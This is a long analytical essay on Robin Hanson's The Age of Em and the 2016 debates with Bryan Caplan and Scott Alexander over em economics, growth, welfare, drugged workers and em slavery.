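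Hanson's best guess is that the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. He thinks minds become too inflexible to compete after perhaps a century of experience, and that jobs change about as often as the economy doubles, which he estimates is once a month. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences about 83 years in a month, so it can do one kind of job for its whole career. Much higher speeds would make it harder for ems to meet, because signals can't travel faster than light. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed can meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres, roughly the size of a city, and faster ems have to be closer still.

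An em who can no longer compete can retire by slowing down. At 1% of its working speed, it costs 1% as much to run and experiences 1% as much, so a year of experience costs the same, but the em's savings have longer to grow. Suppose an em earns 10% above subsistence during a month-long career and saves the surplus. It retires with enough to pay for a tenth of a month at full speed. If its savings can double every month along with the economy, the returns will pay for it to run at about 7% of its old speed for as long as that growth lasts. Many ems in Hanson's world could therefore afford to retire if they had a share in their own wages and chose to save it. Each spur could save very little and might depend on its clan.

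Slow retirees would have little control over how long their retirement lasted. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two in calendar time. If two years of it were left, an em running at 7% of its old speed would experience about 140 more years, and one running at 1% would experience only about 20. Whether retirement continues after that depends on what follows the era, which he doesn't try to predict.

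### What clans are for

Members of a clan would trust one another more than relatives or even identical twins do, so Hanson expects clans to borrow, buy, negotiate and take legal responsibility as units. Shared legal responsibility would be useful, for example, when a spur commits fraud and ends an hour later. Nobody can punish or sue the spur by then, but its clan still has money and a reputation to lose.

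An em could also learn from its clan. It could look at older copies in the same job to see what its life would be like in five years, or find out how other copies had got on with a particular spouse.

Copies of the same em might favour each other for jobs, so Hanson expects firms to need strict rules against nepotism. Elections with one vote per em would work badly, since anyone could gain votes by making copies. He suggests giving faster ems more votes, because running faster costs money, although this would need intrusive monitoring.

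### Small changes to human minds

This account depends on ems staying recognisably human. Hanson compares the brain to old software that programmers have patched so often that changing one part breaks several others. Researchers could adjust it more or less blindly and might find a few hundred or a thousand tweaks that, for example, made an em more focused or optimistic. They could not merge two minds or move a skill from one to another. Selection and tweaks might weaken the desire for sex, art or children, but Hanson thinks ems are very unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether.

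Hanson assumes that early ems would be much like the humans they were copied from, so he uses evidence about people to predict how ems would behave. Others expected employers to alter ems much more with drugs and tweaks, even early on.

The assumption that no one learns to redesign a mind is safer for the beginning of the era than for the end. The era lasts only a year or two, but a typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed and would experience it as one or two thousand years. One of the Future Thinkers interviewers suggested that ems would therefore solve such problems almost at once. Hanson answered that progress should be measured by how often the economy doubles. At one doubling a month, the era contains 12 to 24 doublings, which would take 180 to 360 years at today's pace. He expects each doubling to bring somewhat less innovation than one does now, perhaps half as much. Even at half,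 brain researchers would have to go the equivalent of at least 90 years without learning to redesign a mind.

### Why the economy would double every month

In Hanson's 1998 growth model, machine workers cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. His estimate in the book is much shorter and uses a different method.

Hanson begins with how long factories would take to copy themselves. Machine shops today need about one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain. Some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Today there would be nobody to operate the extra machines, but in an em economy factories could make the workers too.

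This calculation leaves out the diminishing returns of the 1998 model, in which doubling all inputs raised output by only about 70%. Hanson now argues that a second planet just like Earth would produce as much as the first, so doubling everything should double output. He expects ems to have enough land and raw materials for many doublings.

Hanson's other clue is the history of growth. In the rounder figures he now uses, growth became 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of either size would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to between three and twelve weeks. The book's range is one week to one month. Hanson calls the history of growth a weak clue and settles on one month.

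Caplan, in his review for Econlib, called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning rules, scarce resources and any essential task that ems did badly and humans had to do at human speed. He said he would be amazed if ems doubled the growth rate, which would mean the economy would double every seven or eight years.

Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them, and the book is about what happens once the obstacles are gone. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that the growth rate has twice jumped more than fiftyfold. He also thought that a city or nation would try hard to remove obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. In a rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that monthly doubling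 means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and put the chance of such growth at one in a million even if ems arrive.

One in a million is hard to defend after two such jumps. But Caplan is more convincing about the figure of one month, because Hanson's reply shows that people can overcome obstacles, not how quickly. An economy can't keep doubling faster than it can copy its slowest essential part. If the other half of the 3D printer took a hundred times as long to make as the first, the printer would need ten months to copy itself. Hanson was less specific in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which has the economy doubling "every few months or faster". The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), expect AI to make the economy double every year or two.

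Wages would fall to subsistence at any of these speeds, as long as ems could multiply faster than the economy grew. The speed would have more effect on the era's length in calendar years. If the economy doubled every 15 months and the era still contained 12 to 24 doublings, it would last 15 to 30 years. To fit a career into one doubling time, ems would need to run at only about 70 times human speed, so the era would still feel to them like one or two thousand years.

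## 2016: Hanson's case that poor and hard-working ems have lives worth living

Most ems in Hanson's book would live close to subsistence no matter how fast their economy grew, and readers kept asking him why this didn't horrify him. He began answering on his blog, Overcoming Bias, years before the book appeared. He argues that most poor lives are well worth living, and that ems would escape much of what makes poverty hard on humans. He doesn't claim that poverty is as good as wealth.

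### The dreamtime

In "This is the Dream Time" (2009), Hanson argued that life for our distant descendants will be much like life for our distant ancestors, with slow growth, incomes near subsistence, and habits that help people leave descendants. He described rich people today as a brief exception. Their wealth cushions their mistakes, so they can believe wildly false things, have few children and still live long and happily.

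Hanson opens the introduction to *The Age of Em* by telling readers how unusual they are, since most humans were born before 1700 and most of the rest were poorer. He later traces readers' habits to hunter-gatherers, who evolved to show off more in times of plenty, when doing so could win allies for the next time of trouble. People who are always rich by those standards show off nearly all the time, through art, conversation and politics, whether or not it still does them any good. Hanson takes low birth rates as the clearest sign that this can't last, because evolution removes behaviour that leaves fewer descendants. He doubts that people will soon achieve the strict control of reproduction everywhere that would be needed to stop this.

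If he is right, an em on a subsistence wage has returned to normal life. Readers may then be less sure that they should judge em lives against their own. But a normal life need not be a good one, and Hanson concedes in the book that well-adapted behaviour can make life as a whole worse. Nearly fifteen years after the 2009 essay, he admitted in *Dreamtime Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had not thought much at the time about "just how hard and painful it might be" to return to such behaviour.

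### Whether most poor lives have been good

Hanson tries to reassure readers who find subsistence wages frightening. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, he points out that almost all animals have lived on the equivalent of such wages, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people still do. On the book's estimates, about 20 billion people have been born since 1750 and 100 to 200 billion before that, counting near-humans. So 83% to 91% of all people were born before modern growth. Caplan replied that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child.

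The numbers are no comfort, but Hanson's critics still have to decide whether most of those people had lives worth living. If they did, poverty alone can't make an em's life bad. If they didn't, most of human history was a misfortune. A few philosophers would accept that second conclusion and go further. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* discusses David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people at all. He would see every new em as a further harm, however comfortable its life.

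Hanson thinks that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he suggested that doubters watch a documentary about Haitians who had lost relatives and homes but still played, joked and told stories. A film made to show joy can prove only that poor people are sometimes joyful. Hanson also cited a ranking in which the world's five happiest nations were Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico, and said that even in poor nations far more people call themselves happy than unhappy.

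This is better evidence, but income still matters. According to the Center for Global Development's *Another Good Reason to Dislike Low-Bar Global Poverty Lines* (2014), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked for a level of income above which more money stops making people happier, or makes less difference than the usual logarithmic pattern predicts, and found none. In that pattern, each doubling of income adds about the same amount to people's reported happiness. Nigerians can be happier than richer people elsewhere for other reasons and still be less happy than they would be with more money.

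A logarithmic pattern also means that happiness falls steadily as people get poorer, without a sudden drop. Suppose each halving of income takes half a point off a ten-point scale. Someone who starts at 7 and whose income falls to 1/32 of its original level will drop to 4.5. That is a serious loss, but nobody has established where on the scale life stops being worth living, so the surveys can't show whether 4.5 is above that point. Low income therefore implies a worse life, other things equal, but it doesn't imply a life that is barely worth living.

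### Poverty without hunger or dirt

Everything else would not stay the same for ems. Hanson points out that they need never be hungry, ill, dirty or in pain, or die suddenly. Most would have jobs that make at least modest mental demands, superb entertainment in their free time, and a comfortable retirement. This is probably his best argument. Human poverty does much of its harm through cold, hunger and disease, so an em could be as poor as a medieval farmer and much better off. (Caplan thought employers might inflict these hardships on purpose.)

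The argument gives less reason to expect ems to enjoy themselves. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, one participant objected that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure. Ems who cared about them might also lose out to ems who ignored them and concentrated on their work. Hanson answered that an office can be luxurious without being distracting. That is true, but an em who doesn't care how its office looks will get little pleasure from a beautiful one.

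Hanson also expects poverty to hurt less where most people are poor, because it will carry less shame. His own forecast casts some doubt on this, since an em of ordinary speed would have many higher-status ems to compare itself with. In *The Age of Em*, he predicts that faster ems will have higher status, that wealth will vary more than it does among people today, and that society will be divided into more distinct classes.

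Much also depends on how close to subsistence ems would be. Suppose an em works 12 hours a day and can trade any income above subsistence for time off at the same hourly pay. If it earns 1% above subsistence, it could stop work seven minutes early and would have almost no say in how it spent its days. At 10%, apparently Hanson's own guess, it could stop about an hour early. At 50%, it could stop four hours early and live much like an office worker today.

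### People who love their jobs

Employers would copy people who take readily to the work, and Hanson writes of the leading clans that "They love their jobs." He expects ems to be more grateful to exist than we are, because most would remember agreeing to the purpose for which their employers made them. He also expects them to be happier, more optimistic and less neurotic than people today.

Willingness to work and enjoyment of work often go together, since people who hate a job tend to leave it. But customers pay for what a worker produces, not for how much the worker enjoys it. Suppose that in each of 1,000 trades, 100 people are able and willing enough for an employer to consider copying them. Eighty enjoy the work, and 20 do it because they are terrified of failure. If enjoyment makes no difference to output, the best candidate in about 800 of the trades will be someone who enjoys the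 work. If fear makes people slightly more productive, the frightened candidates could be the best in many more than 200 trades, and if it makes them slightly less productive, they might be the best in hardly any.

So selection should keep out people who can't bear the work, but it favours enjoyment only where that improves the work. This leaves open whether people work best in a pleasant mood, a question Bostrom had raised two years earlier.

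One could also ask the ems whether their lives are good. Hanson predicts that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em", because most will remember plenty of recent leisure and a long history of success. But the thousand plumbers in his book also remember a life of leisure, though they spend almost all their hours at work. This hardly matters if plumbing is fun. But if it is tedious, the plumbers will sincerely say their lives are good even though they spend most of them on tedious work, and a judge has to decide whether to accept their reports.

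Employers might also replace depressed or lovesick ems with copies made before the trouble began. This would reduce the time ems spend in misery and remove from the population those with the most reason to complain.

Hanson compares ems to Olympic medallists and heads of state, whom people admire partly for how hard they work. Anyone who finds an em's life contemptible therefore has to explain why a medallist's is not. One explanation is that the medallist chose the sport, can give it up at thirty and has won something very few people get, while an em plumber puts in the effort without the recognition. Admiration for hard work is a good reason not to look down on ems, but it is poor evidence of how they feel, since people also admire soldiers and martyrs without supposing that they enjoy themselves. Hanson's own word for the typical em, "workaholic", comes from "alcoholic" and can suggest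 compulsion rather than enjoyment.

### What our ancestors would have thought of us

To readers who find the em world repellent, Hanson replies that people of almost any era would feel the same about a later one, and that new attitudes come less from moral progress than people think and more from adapting to new conditions. Modern readers are repelled by how their farming ancestors thought about slavery, marriage and sanitation, but those ancestors would also have disliked much about us. Hanson suggests, for example, that most farmers would not have accepted the detailed orders and frequent public rankings that schools train people to put up with at work. He expects ems to think their ways better than ours.

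This is a good reason to distrust first reactions, but they are sometimes right. By Hanson's own account, farmers were sicker than hunter-gatherers, had less leisure and did harder and duller work. A hunter-gatherer could reasonably have objected to farming on those grounds. And few people think their horror of slavery is only a habit they picked up from living in a rich society.

Hanson asks readers to look closely at how ems live before rejecting them, including what ems enjoy, take pride in and would criticise about us. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares readers to parents who are thinking of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He says such parents should first find out how the child lives and ask themselves whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their deepest values. If readers still want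 to disown ems after looking this closely, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

### How people judge a distant future

Hanson evaluates the em world in a late chapter, *Choices*. The em era won't matter to people who care only about the near future. Those who care mainly about the very distant future will judge it by what it leads to, a subject he leaves out of the book. For everyone else, he starts with the standards people already seem to use.

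Hanson cites research by Bain and colleagues (2013), who asked people to evaluate possible societies in 2050. Respondents cared most about whether people would be honest, warm, caring and friendly. They gave a little weight to self-discipline, respect for tradition, equality and meaning in life, and hardly any to pleasure, poverty, freedom or the size of the population.

Ems might do rather well by these standards. Hanson expects them to be more honest, agreeable, cooperative, religious and conscientious than people today, though their society would be less equal in some ways. But his explanation of why people favor these standards makes them less convincing. People think abstractly about remote times, and he suspects that abstract thinking serves partly to make a good impression. By stressing kindness and honesty, people show that they respect moral norms, so their answers may reflect how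 they want to appear more than what would make a future good. Readers who object that ems would be poor are appealing to something the respondents barely considered.

### Total and average welfare

People who judge a world by its total welfare will find ems hard to ignore, mainly because there would be so many. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* recounts that the philosopher Derek Parfit thought it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but nothing similar limits the size of a population. Hanson forecasts many billions of ems, and perhaps trillions. If a trillion of them ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 10^15 years in one calendar year. If 120 billion humans have lived for an average of 30 years each, that is about 280 times as much experience as in all of human history.

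The table uses made-up scores, where zero means a life no better than not existing. It assumes ten billion humans who score 8 each, plus a trillion ems. For simplicity, it counts each em once, regardless of speed.

| Score of each em | Total, in billions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No ems | 80 | 8.00 |
| 9 | 9,080 | 8.99 |
| 2 | 2,080 | 2.06 |
| −1 | −920 | −0.91 |

If Hanson's more cheerful predictions are right and ems are happier than humans, they raise both the total and the average, so he doesn't need to rely on the total. The two measures conflict, as they did in the case of the crowded valley, when ems have lives that are worth living but worse than ours. Someone who judges by the average will think that a trillion ems at 2 have made a good world much worse, even though every em is glad to exist and no human has lost anything.

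Judging by the average has odd results. It counts against having a child who will be happy but slightly less happy than other people. The result also depends on which people one includes. Suppose 100 billion people lived before 1750 and scored 2 each, and the 20 billion born since then scored 8 each. The average over everyone who has ever lived would be 3. Ems who scored 4 would raise that average but lower the average among people alive today.

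Judging by the total leads to the repugnant conclusion, which Hughes had raised with Hanson ten years earlier and which Hanson was willing to accept. It also makes a mistake about the quality of em lives extremely serious. If the score is −1 rather than 2, the size of this world makes it a catastrophe instead of very valuable.

Hanson's book discusses whether ems would deserve charity more than humans living today. Bayesian Investor, who reviewed the book, thought most ems would be too comfortable to deserve charity for being poor. But donations might increase the number of happy ems, and basic utilitarianism might prefer that to helping today's poor. The reviewer thought this argument deserved more respect and more detailed analysis.

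### Hanson's ratings of 2, 5 and 4.9

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson's book describes it, and the age of em if humans die out within a year. Hanson replied the same day that he presents himself in the book as "an expert on facts, not on values", so his personal values should have no bearing on the book's quality.

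Hanson then reinterpreted the questions. Since Caplan had asked about extinction, Hanson assumed Caplan wanted the value of the entire future, and let 0 stand for the worst case and 10 for the best.

| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without ems or any other AI until they naturally die out | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em era and has a decent chance of continuing | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

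The 5 therefore covers the em era and everything that might follow it, not just em lives. If the era were too short to matter in itself and were equally likely to lead to the best or the worst possible future, its expected rating would also be 5. In the passage about disowning descendants, Hanson suggested that an em civilisation would be much better than ours at preventing its own extinction. That could explain much of the gap between 2 and 5 even if em lives were only moderately good.

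Hanson didn't explain to Caplan why the later chances would be decent. Parfit similarly hoped that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen remarks that this is far from saying they will.

The scale also has no neutral point. If the worst case contains enormous suffering, a future with no value could lie anywhere above 0, even above 5. The ratings show that Hanson prefers a future with ems to one without AI, but not how good he thinks either would be.

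Caplan was appalled by the 4.9, and in his follow-up on Econlib (2016) he accused Hanson of treating human extinction as a minor downside of progress. Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. For example, if the scale spanned the value of 10^15 good lives, a fall of 0.1 would equal the loss of 10 trillion good lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

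This answers the charge of indifference, but Caplan also objected to the relative weights. In Hanson's ratings, the extinction of biological humans cancels only a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the em era. Caplan wrote that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for that extinction. Anyone who adds up the welfare of humans and ems on the same scale has to disagree, because some finite number of happy ems would always be enough to outweigh the loss.

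## 2016: critics who expect drugged or docile workers, and Hanson's replies

Hanson's defence of em lives assumes that ems keep human minds and that most of them can leave a cruel employer. Between May and October 2016, two readers who greatly admired him attacked these assumptions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, expected employers to drug ems until they were hardly human. Caplan expected owners to copy docile people and keep the copies as slaves. Both accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that owners would choose whichever minds worked best, but they disagreed with Hanson about what those minds would be like.

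### An economy that serves nobody

Alexander had already written about this kind of competition in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He agreed with Hanson that we live in a dreamtime, and thought art, philosophy and love could flourish because people are unusually safe from "multipolar traps". In such a trap, each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, so they all end up losing it. In a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Alexander predicted that new technology would create more of these traps, and that capitalism and democracy would lose their "inconvenient dependence on human values".

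Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* for Slate Star Codex describes where this could end. He took the idea from the British philosopher Nick Land, though he says he may not be presenting it accurately. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* describes Land as a leading figure in neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement. Alexander starts with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother needs a car to take her child to football practice. The firm then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Banks run by algorithms back the firm, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If every firm did the same, the economy could go on building mines,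 railways and spaceships although nobody wanted anything it made. Alexander calls this an ascended economy and reads Land as welcoming it.

Many readers doubted that such an economy could arise, and Alexander partly agreed in *Ascended Economy?*. He reduced the idea to two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without selling to people. But the first firms in any economy have to sell to people, later firms have to sell to those firms, and nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. It would have to start by accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Alexander did not expect a future like this, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably come first. But he thought something like it would follow from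 Hanson's assumptions without the human-like ems.

A reader of Econlib asked what ems would be making more of every month, and why. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mainly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems is hardware and its upkeep. Whether such an economy benefits anyone therefore depends on whether the ems get anything out of being run.

### Drugs, stimulants and the reward switch

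Alexander places the em world partway between today's economy and the ascended one. Ems have already lost their bodies and the ordinary way of having children. A little further along they lose their leisure, and after that employers start tweaking their minds.

Hanson expects these tweaks to be much stronger than psychiatric drugs. An em has no body to suffer side effects, and a programmer could apply a tweak to one small region of the brain and leave the rest alone. Researchers could test it on thousands of identical copies and restore any that died.

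Alexander expects sexual desire to disappear about ten minutes into the age of em. Hanson writes that ems may try to suppress it, perhaps with a switch they control, since sex takes up time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander remarks that he could suppress a patient's sexual desire today with enough of the antidepressant Paxil.

Employers would then keep their workers on permanent stimulants. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which matter little to an employer who can reload a worker from a backup. Alexander worries that ems would become "neurologically incapable" of letting their minds drift. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em that drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's scenario, the employer would raise this em's dose instead of erasing it.

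The last tweak is control of the brain's reward centres, the regions that produce pleasure and motivation. Stimulating them directly is known as wireheading, a word Alexander is surprised not to find in Hanson's book. Ems who controlled their own reward centres could feel pleasure whenever they liked, so questions about leisure would become irrelevant. If their bosses had control, Alexander thinks the ems would be worse off than slaves. Combined with stimulants, this control could produce workers who think only about their task and never want to think about anything else.

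As with low wages, most people's refusal would not prevent this, and a small gain in output could be enough. A commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that if a modified em did the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry, and its designers could charge 5% of the copies' wages as a licence fee.

Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and the ascended economy. He isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, since "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". He is doubting how much their experience would be worth, which gives no reason to think they would have none. A person who takes Adderall stays conscious, and so presumably would an em on a simulated version. When a commenter on Caplan's review suggested that owners would remove self-awareness and keep the intellect, Hanson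 replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain you could cut out to do this and "leave the rest working fine".

If drugged ems do feel something, how their bosses use the switch matters a great deal. Alexander thinks that, at best, liberal use of pleasure would make the em world a weak version of "hedonium", his word for matter arranged to be as happy as possible. Somebody who cares only about happiness should welcome that. Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds even to people who are truly happy working eighteen hours a day. He opposes such a world anyway, and says he would defend his own values no matter the consequences, although he knows they are provincial and arbitrary.

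### Whether whole human minds work better

Hanson was pleased that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's main claims. But he disagreed about the tweaks, and in *Alexander on Age of Em* he accused Alexander of "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". Hanson argued that human habits and the parts of the brain behind them exist because they once helped people compete, so anyone who wanted more productive workers would usually do better to repair and adapt these parts than to throw most of them out.

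Rest is one of his examples. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander neglect the immediate task but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. People who do only what is in front of them often lose out to colleagues who cultivate contacts and follow office politics. Love and sex can help people form and keep such relationships.

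Hanson's best example is Alexander himself, who had a demanding full-time job and still wrote long, careful essays several times a month. Hanson doubted that Alexander would get substantially more done on drugs that made him forget sex and think only about his current task. He wrote that in an em economy there would be demand for many copies of Alexander more or less as he is.

This is convincing for jobs like Alexander's, in which stray thoughts are part of the work, but much less so for the short-lived copies that do most of the work in Hanson's own book. A spur that ends after an hour can skip its break, and has no career to advance through office politics and no time for romance. An employer could also keep one em normal and sociable and drug only its copies. The plumber who continues from day to day would then have a normal mind and 22 hours off, while the 999 copies that end would each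 spend two hours on stimulants, for a total of 1,998 of the day's 2,022 hours. Hanson would have to show that ordinary human minds do better even at jobs like these.

He also does not answer the objection about reward control. An em that could give itself pleasure at will might stop working, so employers would have good reason to control its pleasure themselves. Crude control might make ems worse at their jobs, because human feelings carry useful information. Boredom, for instance, can warn people that they are wasting their time. But a boss who gave pleasure only for good results would avoid much of this problem.

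### Workaholics

Hanson also appealed, as in his book, to people's respect for workaholics. He had made this case at greater length in *Are Workaholics Human?*, a blog post from about 2010, in which "human" meant having a life that people can respect and that is worth living. He had known quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers, and judged that their lives were usually at least half as worth living as average ones, and often far more. He found them quite recognisably human, though they enjoy fewer stories and less idle conversation. He concluded that a future full of such people would be "more glorious than horrifying".

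For anyone who sums welfare across individuals, half would be plenty, given how many ems there could be. But Hanson's estimate rests on his impressions of people he knew. In Fortune (2015), the psychologist Adrian Furnham distinguishes enthusiasts, who work because they want to, from addicts, who feel they have to. He calls happy, well-adjusted workaholics "rather rare".

Even if happy workaholics are rare, employers could fill the world with them, because they need only about a thousand people to copy. But they would choose enthusiasts only if enthusiasts produced more. One of Hanson's commenters added that many people work hard to rise above others, and might lose this motive in a world with a billion copies of themselves.

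Hanson limited both replies to the early em era, when people could make only small changes to a brain. In 2016 he wrote that he was not offering "any long term assurances". Years earlier, under the post on workaholics, he had told another commenter that our descendants would diverge from us and it was "only a matter of when, not if".

### Caplan's docile slaves

In Hanson's view, both Alexander and Caplan thought competition among workers would turn into something like hell unless moral feelings restrained it. He had half expected this fear from Alexander, but it surprised him in Caplan, a libertarian economist and close friend.

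Caplan thought owners would copy "the most 'robot-like' humans", people with hardly any personal life who would serve an employer without complaint. He also disputed Hanson's claim that pain is a poor way to motivate skilled workers. He argued that employers avoid it today because their workers would quit, but that Stalin's nuclear physicists, who could not quit, quickly built a bomb while working in fear of execution.

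Hanson asked who would think torture could make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan replied on Econlib, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that." He explained that past slave owners had also offered rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everybody below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. With ems, he argued, an owner could instead make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. Every other copy would then have to do as well or suffer terrible pain. Knowing the target was possible, the owner would punish only ems who held back.

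In July 2016, Caplan set out his full argument. Most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, based on what was most profitable. Slavery would be most profitable, since they could select docile people and knew exactly what each copy could do. Later generations of humans would have little reason to change this, because kindness would cost more as the number of ems grew and docile ems would not rebel. He concluded that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

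Caplan did not find this frightening, because he thought ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. Readers who think a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious can accept every step of his argument and still find the result appalling.

Caplan's first step depends on sympathy, which he thinks has a huge influence on how people treat one another. After the two had lunch, Hanson tried to restate this view in *My Caplan Turing Test*, and Caplan graded the attempt. Caplan held that Americans would not enslave Canadians even if it were profitable, but he expected people to treat ems worse than animals and more like characters in a video game. As evidence he cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which feelings change as soon as somebody who looks human turns out to be a machine. A reader countered with a story about a person racked with guilt for hurting a robot that shrieked and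 bled. Both examples are fiction, and neither shows how people would respond to an em that had a dead friend's voice and begged for its life.

### What the history of slavery suggests

Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery. Hanson did a quick review and, in *The Future of Slavery*, distinguished several ways people have divided control over a worker's actions, income and pain.

| Arrangement | What the worker controls | Typical cases |
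|---|---|---|
| Full control | Very little, and the owner often threatens pain | Rowing galleys, digging silver, picking cotton |
| Mixed control | Many details of the work, and some income or status | Household slaves, complex jobs |
| Debt | Job, home and way of life, as long as the payments continue | Borrowers, sharecroppers, some slaves in southern US cities |
| Ransom | The same, after the worker or friends have bought these rights | Freed slaves, who often owed the price to somebody else |

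Full control suits simple work that an overseer can easily check. When a job requires judgement, care or a pleasant manner, the worker knows things the owner doesn't and can do a lot of damage. Owners of slaves who did such work rarely used pain, and they let the slaves keep part of what they earned. Since most em jobs would be complex, Hanson expected debt to serve owners and lenders about as well as slavery, without harming motivation as slavery does. He still thought full control would probably be more efficient in some parts of such a large economy.

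Wages near subsistence also leave little for an owner to take. Suppose an em costs 100 to run, and a free one produces 110 and keeps it all. An owner who pays only the running costs gains at most 10, before paying for guards. That gain disappears if slavery cuts output by about 9%. But early in the era, an em that cost 100 to run might earn 1,000, because few copies would exist. Its owner would profit even if force cut its output in half. A lender could demand most of the same surplus without force, but an owner who regarded ems as machines might not think of offering a loan.

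If terror raises output, as Caplan believes, the example gives the opposite result, and slaves would undercut even free workers paid only subsistence wages. His Soviet case is poor evidence for this, because patriotism and rewards also motivated the physicists, and free scientists in the United States had already built a bomb at least as quickly. But Caplan was right that most research on motivation deals with people who can quit, so it can't show how well terror works on people who can't quit.

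Hanson found no studies of how docility affected the value of a slave. Psychologists group docility with traits that tend to accompany neuroticism, which lowers productivity in most jobs today, and agreeableness, which raises it. He did find that buyers in the American South paid more for artisans and for slaves guaranteed not to run away. They paid less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell them, perhaps because buyers suspected trouble. These prices suggest that buyers cared about obedience as well as skill.

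Caplan replied that docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend money on frightening them, and that owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. Hanson answered that docility is worth a lot only if rebellion is frequent and expensive, and in that case free workers have an advantage. He added that if owners avoid rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, they lose creativity and initiative, which also gives free workers an advantage. This is a good argument against extreme docility, but it doesn't rule out moderately obedient ems who are also brilliant. Employers who search billions of people for a thousand originals might find some.

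One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, thought human owners would struggle to supervise ems. If an owner checks once a day on ems who run at 1,000 times human speed, the ems experience about 2.7 years between visits. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. Owners could appoint em overseers, but would then depend on ems whom they could hardly supervise.

### Volunteers

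Hanson's other defence is that the first people scanned would be successful volunteers from a world that forbids slavery, who would not volunteer if they expected to wake up as slaves. The scan would destroy their brains, so scanning them without their consent would mean killing people whom the law already treats as human.

This makes Caplan's starting point harder to reach. A person who thinks an em is only a machine would see the scan as suicide, so most volunteers would believe ems are people and would probably insist on legal protection. But that protection has to last as long as the copies do, and Hanson admitted that he could not "offer much assurance" that attitudes to slavery would stay the same. He also saw that if the law ever allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job that suited slaves.

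In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) also corrected Hanson's history. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but according to Hansen the figure was at least 25% in Tennessee and as high as 57% in South Carolina. Hansen objected to equating slavery with indentured servitude, in which people sold their labour for a fixed number of years. He also questioned Hanson's claim that white men had fathered only 1–2% of slave children, since in some interviews as many as 10% of former slaves said their father was white.

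Hansen's point about credit weakens Hanson's forecast the most. Hanson had suggested that credit market failures might explain why southern slaves did not become debtors, and he listed better credit markets among the trends that discourage slavery. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. Good credit can therefore support slavery where the law permits it. The corrected population figures also show that slavery can spread through much of an economy when the main crop suits it. They don't contradict Hanson's claim that owners treated skilled slaves differently, but they make the law look more important to the future of ems and the efficiency of debt look less important.

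### The audit of five pages

The two economists also tried to measure how much of the book depended on docility. Caplan had guessed that if owners copied robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered much less and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, about half the book, and reported the results in *Hanson's Predictions*.

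Caplan agreed with Hanson's point on page 189 that firms could displace their competitors by copying whole teams of productive workers. In response to page 216, he asked why virtual beings would crowd into huge cities. Hanson cited the signal delay between fast ems. On page 304, Hanson suggests that ems, who never catch a cold, may plead temporary mental illness to get out of things they don't want to do. Caplan objected that robot-like workers would not make excuses.

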